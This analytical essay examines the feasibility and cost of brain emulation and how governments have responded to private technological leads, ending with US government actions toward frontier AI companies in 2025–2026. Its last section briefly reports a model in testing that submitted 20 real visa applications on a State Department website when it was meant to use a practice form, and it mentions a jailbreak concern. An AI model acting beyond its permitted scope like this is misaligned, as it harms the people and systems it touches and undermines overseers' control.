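Anyone who counts public and private money assumes that more brain maps will eventually lead to an emulation. Skeptics doubt this, and their strongest evidence is the lack of adequate recordings of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues, who favor emulation, report that the largest recordings of single neurons usually last minutes to hours, at most a hundredth of the animal's life. Most capture 1 to 30 images a second, too few to follow individual spikes, and experimenters usually have to hold the animal's head still. Brains also use hundreds of chemical signals that change how neurons respond, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them.

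Money alone would not solve the problem of recording every neuron in a mammal's brain. Microscopes can see only so far into living tissue, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recording to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, and they note that physics may set an upper limit on what can be recorded.

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Some researchers think neurons and synapses will be enough. Others expect a faithful model to require glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, direct electrical junctions between neurons, or even the shapes of individual molecules. The answer affects the value of the maps that governments have paid for. Electron microscopes show the shape of a neuron very well but reveal little about which proteins sit at its synapses. If those proteins matter, researchers may have to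 map much of the tissue again with molecular labels. That would favor groups such as E11 Bio, whose method can add such labels, over those that have invested in electron microscopes.

When a model fails, its builders cannot easily tell whether they left out something essential or set the existing parameters badly. The Santa Cruz team could fix its fly network, which failed to produce the escape jump, because earlier researchers had studied that circuit in living flies for decades. Nobody has comparable knowledge of most circuits in the mouse brain, let alone the human brain.

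The worm C. elegans is again the standard example. In the forty years since the first wiring diagram, researchers have mapped worms of both sexes and at five stages of development. OpenWorm, an open-source project that volunteers began in 2011 to build a complete digital worm, has not finished one. Few scientists have worked on the problem, so this does not show that emulation is impossible. But a complete map has existed for decades without leading to a faithful model, which is a reason to doubt any company's plan to go from a partial mouse map to a mouse emulation in two years.

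### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project, the one large public program that began with something like emulation as its goal, is also the most discouraging precedent. In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Switzerland, said a detailed simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. The European Commission chose his project as one of its flagship research programs in 2013. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in which they criticized the plan as too narrow and the management as too opaque, and threatened to boycott the project. After a mediator reviewed it, the project's partners replaced the leadership and moved the emphasis from a single simulation to shared databases, brain atlases and computing tools. The project ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without producing a simulated human brain.

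Tangermann writes that the Human Brain Project fell "largely flat". That is a fair judgment of Markram's original promise, but too harsh for the project as a whole. Its atlas and software are still in use, and Jülich, where Diesmann's team now works on JUPITER, was one of its main partners.

The reasons for the change of course matter as much as the result to a government that might consider its own emulation program. The project had money and supercomputers, but it lacked the data to set its parameters and the consent of the scientists it needed. A state program would face both shortages today. Many neuroscientists depend on the public budgets that would fund it, so they have reason to oppose an expensive goal they consider premature. This may also help explain why NIH describes its connectome work so modestly.

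Thomas Nowotny, a professor at the University of Sussex, makes the same objection to the newest large runs. Researchers may be able to make simulations as large as a brain, he told New Scientist, but "we can't make simulations of the brain". A larger network with estimated wiring contains more neurons but no more information about how any real brain is connected. Diesmann's hope that full-scale networks will reveal unexpected behavior could still be right. But to show that a human brain behaves the same way, his team would have to compare the model with recordings, and single-cell recordings of the human brain cover only tiny samples.

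### Replies to the skeptics

Optimists answer that skeptics have been judging the field by outdated tools. Schons writes that he found the idea of emulation absurd in 2023, when a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. He now thinks roughly five years would be enough, because of advances in expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and automated proofreading. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. They also estimate that the amount of neural data researchers can record at once has grown about a hundredfold since 2008.

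This reply is good on mapping but much weaker on recording. A hundredfold gain still leaves most of a mouse's neurons unrecorded, and the three advances that changed Schons's mind all concern wiring. The optimists would infer function from structure instead, but a rule learned in a fish may not hold in a mouse, and researchers might find this out only after paying for the mouse map.

An experiment could replace the long argument among experts over how much biological detail a brain emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues want wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals. With those data, modelers could remove one ingredient of a model at a time and see which removals make its predictions worse. The experiment would be cheap by the field's standards, and a government or a donor could pay for it without committing to emulate a mammal.

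### What to expect by 2031

If governments are ahead, the NIH teams should deliver their map of 10 cubic millimeters of mouse brain, and a method that works at larger scale, by about August 2028, when the current awards end, and NIH should then fund the second half of its ten-year program. Companies would keep building models from public maps, and any advance they announced would be available to rivals within a year or so. The case for a government lead would look much weaker if E11 Bio or a company mapped a larger piece of the mouse brain first, or if Congress let the BRAIN Initiative shrink to its ordinary funding and NIH dropped the program halfway.

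If the skeptics are right, no model of a mammal's brain will meet the requirements for a minimal emulation by 2031, whoever builds it. Fly models will also reproduce more reflexes but still handle learning poorly, and human-scale simulations will grow larger without better wiring. Work on Janelia's zebrafish is most likely to prove the skeptics wrong. A model built from that fish would be strong evidence against them if it correctly predicted how other fish respond when researchers stimulate neurons not used to fit the model.

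Eon's mouse emulation is due well before 2031. People who trust the public programs and people who doubt the whole field should both expect the company to miss its date or to meet it by defining emulation loosely. They would disagree about what a government should do next. A state that wanted its own program could begin with the maps and laboratories it already funds, but if the skeptics are right, it would soon run into the same lack of data as the Human Brain Project.

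## Whether private money can pay for a human emulation

The Human Brain Project spent about €600 million and still lacked the data for its model. Eon Systems, which wants to emulate a human, has raised $3.5 million. Whether a private group could pay for a human emulation depends largely on the cost of mapping a brain, because mapping is the largest cost that anyone has estimated in detail.

### The price of one neuron

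Researchers compare mapping projects by cost per neuron, which covers everything from preparing the tissue to proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues put this cost at about $100 for recent zebrafish work, down from $16,500 for the first worm. At that rate, mapping a young fish with at least 100,000 neurons would cost $10 million or more. Schons reports a similar total for Janelia's zebrafish project, although that sum also paid for recordings.

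| Price per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| 12 cents | $8 million | $10 billion |

The price of mapping a brain fell about 165-fold in roughly forty years, to $100 per neuron. To map a human brain for $10 billion, researchers would have to cut the price about another 860-fold, to 12 cents per neuron.

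They would also have to start from a higher price than $100, because mammal neurons are larger and more complex. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts a mouse brain at about 29,000 times the volume of a fly brain, with only 500 times as many neurons. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) puts the volume ratio at about 6,500. Even on Payne's figure, there is 13 times as much tissue to image and check for each mouse neuron as for each fly neuron.

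Proofreading a pyramidal cell, one of the hardest mouse neurons to trace, takes 40 hours, which Zanichelli and colleagues price at $400, assuming an outsourced wage of $10 an hour. A laboratory that buys the service might pay $500 to $1,000. If each of the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain cost $400 to $1,000, proofreading the whole brain would cost $28 billion to $70 billion.

The price also depends on how thoroughly people check the map. *Autoproof* (2025) calls it intractable to verify an entire automated reconstruction, so proofreaders usually work toward a chosen level of completeness. A connectome may therefore be cheap because it is less complete, but the survey's definition of a minimal brain emulation requires a complete map with verified connections.

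### How a mouse went from billions of dollars to $100 million

In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes. Schons quotes its figures as $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Payne adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons with software, for a total of $8 billion to $22 billion. He says proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the cost, but by the figures he quotes it is 86 to 95 percent.

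Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts proofreading at about 100,000 person-years. That is roughly three hours per neuron, far below the 40 hours for a pyramidal cell, so Wellcome presumably expected most neurons to be much easier to proofread or proofreaders to leave many incomplete. Wellcome recommended a timeline of 10 to 15 years.

Schons now puts the cost of mapping a mouse brain at about $100 million. Payne, who co-founded E11 Bio and has an interest in its success, predicted in December 2024 that the cost would fall at least a hundredfold within five years. Both estimates rely on expansion microscopy and protein barcodes, and Schons's also relies on PATHFINDER, Google's tracing software.

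Expansion microscopy lets a laboratory replace electron microscopes, which cost between $500,000 and $10 million each, with light microscopes. Payne expects similar resolution and speed at a tenth of the cost. In a 2025 demonstration called LICONN, researchers using a standard light microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimeter of mouse brain. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain. Other teams have imaged entire mouse brains far faster, but at a resolution too low for a connectome, and nobody has combined that speed with LICONN's detail.

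E11 Bio (2025) estimates that its barcodes are over 750 times more diverse than the labels in earlier color-based methods. Delivering them is harder, because viruses must carry the barcode genes into neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a recent virus that travels through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of the brain's cells. E11's schedule also requires the number of barcodes and the amount of imaged tissue to grow about tenfold every year to produce a complete mouse brain map by the end of 2029.

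Google's researchers reported that PATHFINDER raised proofreading speed 84-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a potential "step-change" if it holds for other datasets and kinds of imaging, since the test used one high-quality type of electron microscopy. Schons says the tool can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometers of tissue an hour. If that is one person's rate, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years, and cost $74 million in wages at $10 an hour.

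If PATHFINDER did cut Wellcome's proofreading costs 84-fold and nothing else changed, proofreading would cost $83 million to $250 million, but imaging and tracing would still cost about $1 billion, for a total of $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion. To reach $100 million, a project would need every saving at once. With Payne's discounts, imaging would cost about $30 million and tracing $8 million to $80 million, so a project could spend most or all of its budget before proofreading began. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons puts the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", which is easier to defend. He expects later ones to cost tens of millions, because the microscopes will already be paid for.

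Storage would add to the cost. Payne says that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so he wants software to compress them as they arrive. This is especially risky for emulation, because nobody yet knows which details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want the first whole-brain projects to keep enough raw data to show structures inside cells. A team that discarded its images to save money could not check them for missing details if its model failed.

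### Scaling from a mouse to a human

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but about 2,400 times the volume. Imaging and storage costs scale with volume, so they rise about twice as much as the number of neurons. Schons multiplies the $100 million cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that. Multiplying by the volume ratio instead would give $240 billion for the first.

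Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel. At the prices they give, buying the microscopes alone would cost $15 billion to $300 billion, and maintaining them would cost a similar amount every three to five years. They compare the facility needed to a modern semiconductor plant and say it would be far larger than any existing neuroscience center.

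A human project would also lose one of the savings behind the low cost of a mouse connectome, because E11's barcodes do not work on donated brains. Software would have to trace human neurons by their shape or by proteins they already contain. Scaling up the cost of a barcoded mouse connectome therefore underestimates the cost of a human one.

The images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, while the world had an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025. Compression can shrink such images 128-fold without harming the tracing of neurons, which would reduce them to about 16 to 22 exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues say most operators of large data centers do not disclose their capacity but can store up to several exabytes, so even the compressed images would probably need more than one site. If researchers also needed to see which proteins sat at each synapse, the data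 would grow with every extra color, and imaging in 30 colors would produce 30 times as much.

### Recording, testing and running the model

Money could pay for a map of a human brain, but no amount would pay for matching recordings of its activity. Zanichelli and colleagues consider single-neuron recording across the whole human brain "permanently out of reach". A human project would instead have to fund research on how to infer activity from structure. Schons thinks a series of studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show how much data this needs, and is surprised by how little work people have done on it. Research in mice gives the approach some support. In 2021 Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one region of the mouse cortex, though strength is only one of the many properties a model needs, and the result may not hold in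 other regions.

The lack of recordings also makes the result hard to test. Researchers can record a mouse's neurons under controlled conditions and compare them with the model, but for a human they would have only samples from a few patients who needed brain surgery, and the model's behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that behavior alone cannot confirm that an emulation works as the brain does. A funder could therefore spend tens of billions of dollars and be unable to prove that the product was an emulation rather than a good simulation. Private investors would probably mind this less than scientists would, as long as the model was useful.

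Running the model would be much cheaper than building it. Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons would need about 10 exaFLOP/s, or ten billion billion calculations a second, and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has over 5.4 petabytes of suitable memory. Colossus, a cluster the AI company xAI assembled in 2024, could in theory exceed 100 exaFLOP/s at reduced precision. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a leading supercomputer at $600 million, less than 1 percent of the $100 billion Schons gives for the map.

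These estimates are much less certain than they look. For the mouse, Schons gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s, while the survey he co-wrote gives about 0.1, a difference of 50 to 100 times. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom put the human requirement anywhere between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> calculations a second, depending on how much biological detail matters. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out the cost of fitting the model to data, because they could find no reliable figures for it. Neither of their two cases includes long-term learning, so an emulation built to either one could not form new memories.

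### What AI could save

AI is most likely to lower the cost of proofreading. Each human correction can help train the next version of the software, and the stock of corrections is growing. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) released 716,485 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps and trained a single model on them. They still described proofreading as the step that limits the speed of the whole process.

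If AI made both tracing and proofreading free, Wellcome's estimate for the mouse would fall from at least $8 billion to the cost of imaging alone, which it put at $200–300 million. But the same imaging, scaled by volume to a human brain, would cost $480–720 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues think engineers could make electron microscopes at least ten times faster, and a tenfold speedup would bring this down to about $50–70 billion. AI might help, but it would have to improve microscopes and tissue handling, which is much harder than reading images.

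Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole pipeline. He writes that the pipeline has dozens of interdependent steps, that chemistry and physics set how long many of them take, and that people learn to handle brain tissue through years of practice. His argument is stronger about time than about money. A gel may take just as long to swell in 2035, but a laboratory could run many more samples at once if robots did the work of technicians. AI could therefore make a human connectome much cheaper to produce, but not much faster.

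### What private funders could afford and what they have funded

The largest technology companies could afford a human connectome. Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Schons's $100 billion, spread over ten years, would take 1.4 percent of that amount each year. But the companies spend this money on equipment they expect to earn a return from, and a brain map that others could copy would earn them very little. Google contributes software and engineers to maps that others pay for, and none of the four has announced a program to emulate a brain.

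Donors have far less and have spread it widely. Astera's $1 billion would cover a mouse connectome on the more optimistic estimates, but Astera has promised the money to several kinds of work. At $400 a neuron, Eon's entire seed round would pay to proofread about 9,000 mouse neurons, or one in 8,000 of those in a mouse brain.

Advocates sometimes argue that the field is so small that one donor could transform it. In their short summary, Zanichelli and colleagues support this by estimating global funding of basic neuroscience at "roughly $0.5 billion per year" over the past 20 years. The BRAIN Initiative alone received more than that in both 2022 and 2023, so the figure can hardly cover all basic neuroscience worldwide. They do not list what they counted, which may be only the kinds of research that their survey reviews. Until they publish a breakdown, a donor should not assume that $500 million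 would double the world's annual spending on basic neuroscience.

### Who can pay at each stage

| Stage | Estimated cost | Who could pay | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation of an insect or young fish | $100 million to the low hundreds of millions | one large donor or a well-funded company | Schons; Zanichelli and colleagues |
| First mouse connectome | $100 million to $300 million if every saving works; over $1 billion if only proofreading gets cheaper | a large donor, a technology company or a government | Schons; Payne |
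| First mouse emulation | about $1 billion, possibly $10 billion | a group of donors, a technology company or a government | Schons |
| First human connectome | about $100 billion at today's equipment prices | the largest technology companies or a coalition of governments | Schons |
| First human emulation | tens of billions by the late 2040s, possibly hundreds | the largest technology companies or a coalition of governments | Schons |
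| Running one finished human model | about 20,000 graphics processors | any large cloud company | Schons |

Schons estimates that a human emulation would cost less than the human connectome it requires, because he expects prices to fall by the 2040s but uses current prices for the connectome. He says his costs could be off by a factor of ten, so the table is a better guide to the order of the stages than to the amounts.

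A private group could plausibly pay for the insect or fish emulation alone, though nobody has offered the money. One wealthy person could afford it, the equipment already exists, and the work would show how much data a model needs.

The mouse is the first stage at which private money might run out before the work is finished. A company could raise a few hundred million dollars for a mouse connectome if investors believed Schons's figures, and AI companies have raised much larger sums. But the connectome would not be a product, and investors would then have to pay several times as much for the emulation. Eon plans to reach a mouse by early 2028 but has no visible source for this money. Governments and foundations have less need for a product, which is one reason the connectome is likely to come from public programs even if a company builds the emulation.

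Only a few companies have enough money to pay for a human emulation, and they have no reason to do so today. A convincing mouse emulation could give them one if it learned or solved problems in ways that ordinary AI could not. On Schons's dates, that would happen in the 2030s at the earliest. Governments would see the same result at the same time. A company that then began a $100 billion project would have to buy thousands of microscopes and employ a large staff for years, and it could not hide this from the state in which it operated.

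## How governments answered private leads in other technologies

No government has yet had to respond to a private lead in brain emulation, so forecasts have to rely on precedent and law. In gene sequencing, cryptography, nuclear physics and AI, companies or academics moved ahead of governments, at least in public. Officials competed with them, tried to silence them, hired them, restricted their sales or ignored them, often doing several of these at once.

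### The human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a public effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA by 2005, for about $3 billion. NIH and the US Department of Energy led it with partners abroad, and the Wellcome Trust paid for most of the British share. By early 1998 the laboratories had finished less than 5 percent of the sequence. That May Craig Venter, a former NIH biologist, told the project's leaders that he and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer were founding a company, later named Celera, to sequence the whole genome in three years for a few hundred million dollars.

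Celera's advantage was a method that skipped the mapping step. The public laboratories first sorted the genome into large mapped pieces and then sequenced each one. Celera planned to break the whole genome into millions of fragments, read them all and use computers to find the overlaps. Many geneticists expected this to leave gaps, because human DNA is full of repeated passages. Perkin-Elmer sold the same new sequencing machine to both sides, so Celera could not keep a lead in equipment.

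The Wellcome Trust, a charity, was the first to respond when a private effort to sequence the human genome was announced in May 1998. Within a week it promised its laboratory near Cambridge another £110 million, so that the laboratory could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. In September the American agencies moved their deadline for finishing the genome up to 2003 and added an interim goal of a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft up to the spring of 2000 and gave three laboratories $81.6 million to meet that date. Total American spending on the project rose by less than a fifth, from about $304 million in 1998 to about $361 million in 2000. The agencies sped up mainly by accepting a rough draft first and concentrating the work in a few large centers.

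The public laboratories had also agreed at a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, two years before Celera existed, to post new sequence online within 24 hours. Celera could not do the same without giving up its business, because nobody could charge much for access to public sequence. The rule also helped Celera, which combined the public data with its own, while the public laboratories could not add Celera's data to theirs. In March 2000 President Bill Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair declared that raw genome data should be free to scientists everywhere, and Celera's shares fell by about a fifth in a day. This commitment to openness was fairly new. In the early 1990s NIH itself had applied for patents on thousands of gene fragments that Venter's laboratory had found, and it gave up only in 1994.

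On June 26, 2000, Clinton announced the draft at the White House with Venter and Francis Collins, who led the public project, beside him. Both versions still had gaps, and the public project declared its sequence finished in 2003. Celera struggled to sell its data because the public project released its own for free. It turned to drug development, and in 2005 it released its sequence to the public database.

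In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams measured how Celera's temporary control of some genes affected later work on them. Celera had sequenced roughly 1,700 genes that the public project had not yet reached. Academics could look them up, but firms had to negotiate with Celera to use them commercially. Celera's control of each gene ended when the public laboratories sequenced it, within about two years. Williams compared these genes with genes that had been public from the start, counting later scientific papers, known links to disease and diagnostic tests. She found 20 to 30 percent less research and product development on Celera's genes, and the gap persisted after the restrictions ended.

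Williams's result does not count the time Celera saved by speeding up the public project, nor does it show that every kind of private claim hinders research. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes whose patent applications succeeded with genes whose applications failed, and found no measurable effect on later research. A patent requires its owner to publish the invention, whereas Celera relied mostly on contracts that controlled access to a database. A company that kept a mouse connectome behind a subscription would be in Celera's position, and might hold back neuroscience even after losing its lead.

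### Public-key cryptography

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a line that others could tap. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had reached a similar idea on his own. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a complete cipher, RSA. Each user publishes the product of two large prime numbers, which lets anyone encrypt a message to that user. Decrypting the message requires the two primes, and nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from a large enough product.

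Academics were the first to publish the main ideas of public-key cryptography, but three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already worked them out between 1970 and 1974. The agency made little use of the ideas and kept its work secret until 1997, so for more than twenty years outsiders believed that universities had beaten the state to one of the most important ideas in cryptography.

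The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had never dealt with a large open research community. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society of engineers that its members might break arms export laws by sharing cryptography papers with foreigners. MIT, which had promised a copy of the RSA paper to any Scientific American reader who sent a stamped envelope, delayed the mailing for some months. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

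In April 1978 the Patent Office, acting for the NSA, issued two secrecy orders, which forbid inventors to disclose their inventions on national security grounds. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device. The other went to Carl Nicolai and his partners, who had built a cheap voice scrambler for radios. Neither invention was a public-key system, and the Stanford and MIT patent applications went through without an order. By then the government could not have recalled those ideas, since Scientific American had described RSA the previous August. Davida's university protested and the press took up both cases. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

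Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then said that he would like the kind of authority over cryptography that the Energy Department had over atomic research. Congress did not give it to him. Early in 1981 a panel of the American Council on Education proposed a voluntary system instead, in which authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication but could ignore its comments. Davida, a member of the panel, dissented. In 1980 the National Science Foundation had told Adleman that the NSA wanted to take over part of the funding for his research. He refused because he did not want the agency to decide whether he could publish.

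Export controls lasted much longer than the secrecy orders. The government treated strong encryption as a munition, and through much of the 1990s American companies could readily export only products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student used idle computers to find one in eight days. The controls also did little to stop software from spreading over the internet. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, reached users abroad soon after he released it in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charges.

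In 1993 the government offered a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt phone calls but let officials keep copies of the keys. Almost nobody bought it. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so the export controls were costing American companies sales without keeping much encryption from foreigners. In January 2000 the Clinton administration allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review. The controls did not stop strong encryption from spreading, but for about a decade they left many foreign customers with weak versions of American software.

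### Nuclear fission before the state took over

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He filed for patents the next year. He feared that Germany might use the idea, so he tried to give a patent to the British government to keep it secret. The War Office saw no reason for secrecy, but in 1936 the Admiralty accepted the patent and kept it unpublished until 1949. Szilard had not identified uranium as the right element, so nobody could yet apply the idea, and the Admiralty appears to have done no research on it.

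At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium, and they published the result in January 1939. Szilard, by then in New York, borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent radium for his own experiments, and he asked physicists in America and France to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, his collaborator at Columbia University, reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, which was enough to end the pact. In April the group reported in *Nature* that each fission released several neutrons, which made a chain reaction plausible. Within days two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible explosive.

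A second attempt to withhold fission research worked better. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published Berkeley's discovery of element 93, which pointed toward plutonium, and British physicists complained that it would help Germany. American journals then let a committee led by the physicist Gregory Breit decide which papers to hold back. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley sent its papers on the discovery of plutonium to the journal early in 1941, which did not print them until 1946. No law required this. Publication had also become harder to defend, because Germany had conquered France and was fighting Britain. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

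Szilard drafted a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt of the danger of an atomic bomb and urging him to act. Albert Einstein signed it, and an intermediary delivered it in October 1939. Roosevelt appointed a committee to look into a bomb, and it provided $6,000 for materials. In April 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation gave $1.15 million, about 190 times as much, toward a giant cyclotron for Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. A cyclotron accelerates charged particles along a spiral path between the poles of a magnet until they can disrupt atomic nuclei. The foundation was funding physics and medicine, not weapons. For several months, private donors gave far more to American nuclear physics than Roosevelt's committee did.

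Officials took the atomic bomb seriously once they learned how small it could be. A bomb that needed tons of uranium would be too heavy for any aircraft to carry. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium might be enough. Their figure was far too low, but it led the British government to set up an expert committee, which concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

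The US government had already begun to take over. In June 1940 a new federal defense research body took charge of the uranium committee, and that autumn it gave Columbia a $40,000 contract. After the British conclusion reached Washington, Roosevelt approved a much larger effort in October 1941 and told only a handful of officials about the policy. Engineers soon adapted the magnet from Lawrence's unfinished cyclotron to separate uranium. The government took over largely through contracts, after the leading scientists had spent two years asking it to do so.

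### Frontier AI companies in 2025 and 2026

A few American companies build the most capable general AI models. One of them, Anthropic, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military was soon using Anthropic's Claude models in classified systems. As customers, officials therefore learned what the technology could do and that Anthropic attached conditions to it.

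According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Negotiations failed in February 2026. President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had mostly kept for foreign threats. The formal determination was dated March 3, four days after the public announcement. It barred Anthropic from the department's contracts and from other contractors' work for the department.

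Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the first law, which the judge read as requiring a bad motive by the supplier. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under that law without intending harm.

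Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the majority's reasons. Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during a mission, and the court found this fear reasonable. An army has good reason to worry when the maker of its equipment can object to how it fights. But the ordinary remedy was to buy from someone else, which would not have required other contractors to drop Claude from their Pentagon work. The court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates, although the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

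Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support, arguing that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons afterward. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

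The designation has not crippled Anthropic. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, a record for a stock market listing according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares closed the first day 17 percent above the offer price.

A letter from the Commerce Department had a more immediate effect. On June 12 the department ordered Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and applied even to its own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer.

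Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards, and said officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow one. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* also quotes Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who thought the government should be able to block dangerous models, but under clear rules that apply to everyone.

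Commerce lifted the restriction on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, call the order the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations up to that point. The order also affected OpenAI, which at the government's request at first released its next model only to partners the administration had approved.

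After June the administration turned to negotiated rules. In early August it met the leading companies at the White House to discuss a rulebook for frontier models, which it kept private, annoying smaller laboratories (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). On September 29 six companies, including Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with Trump, four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, dedicated teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work (iDNES.cz, 2026, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means the government cannot enforce it in court.

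On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", using the administration's new term for AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations. Under its charter, it will consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Democrats in Congress objected that a task force cannot replace enforceable protections.

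In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website. The task force replied that developers must disclose such incidents at once. It also assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, but he also wanted to avoid "holding people back". In November, the Justice Department added its own task force to coordinate AI-related prosecutions and lawsuits.

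By December the six companies in the accord had set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also aimed to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

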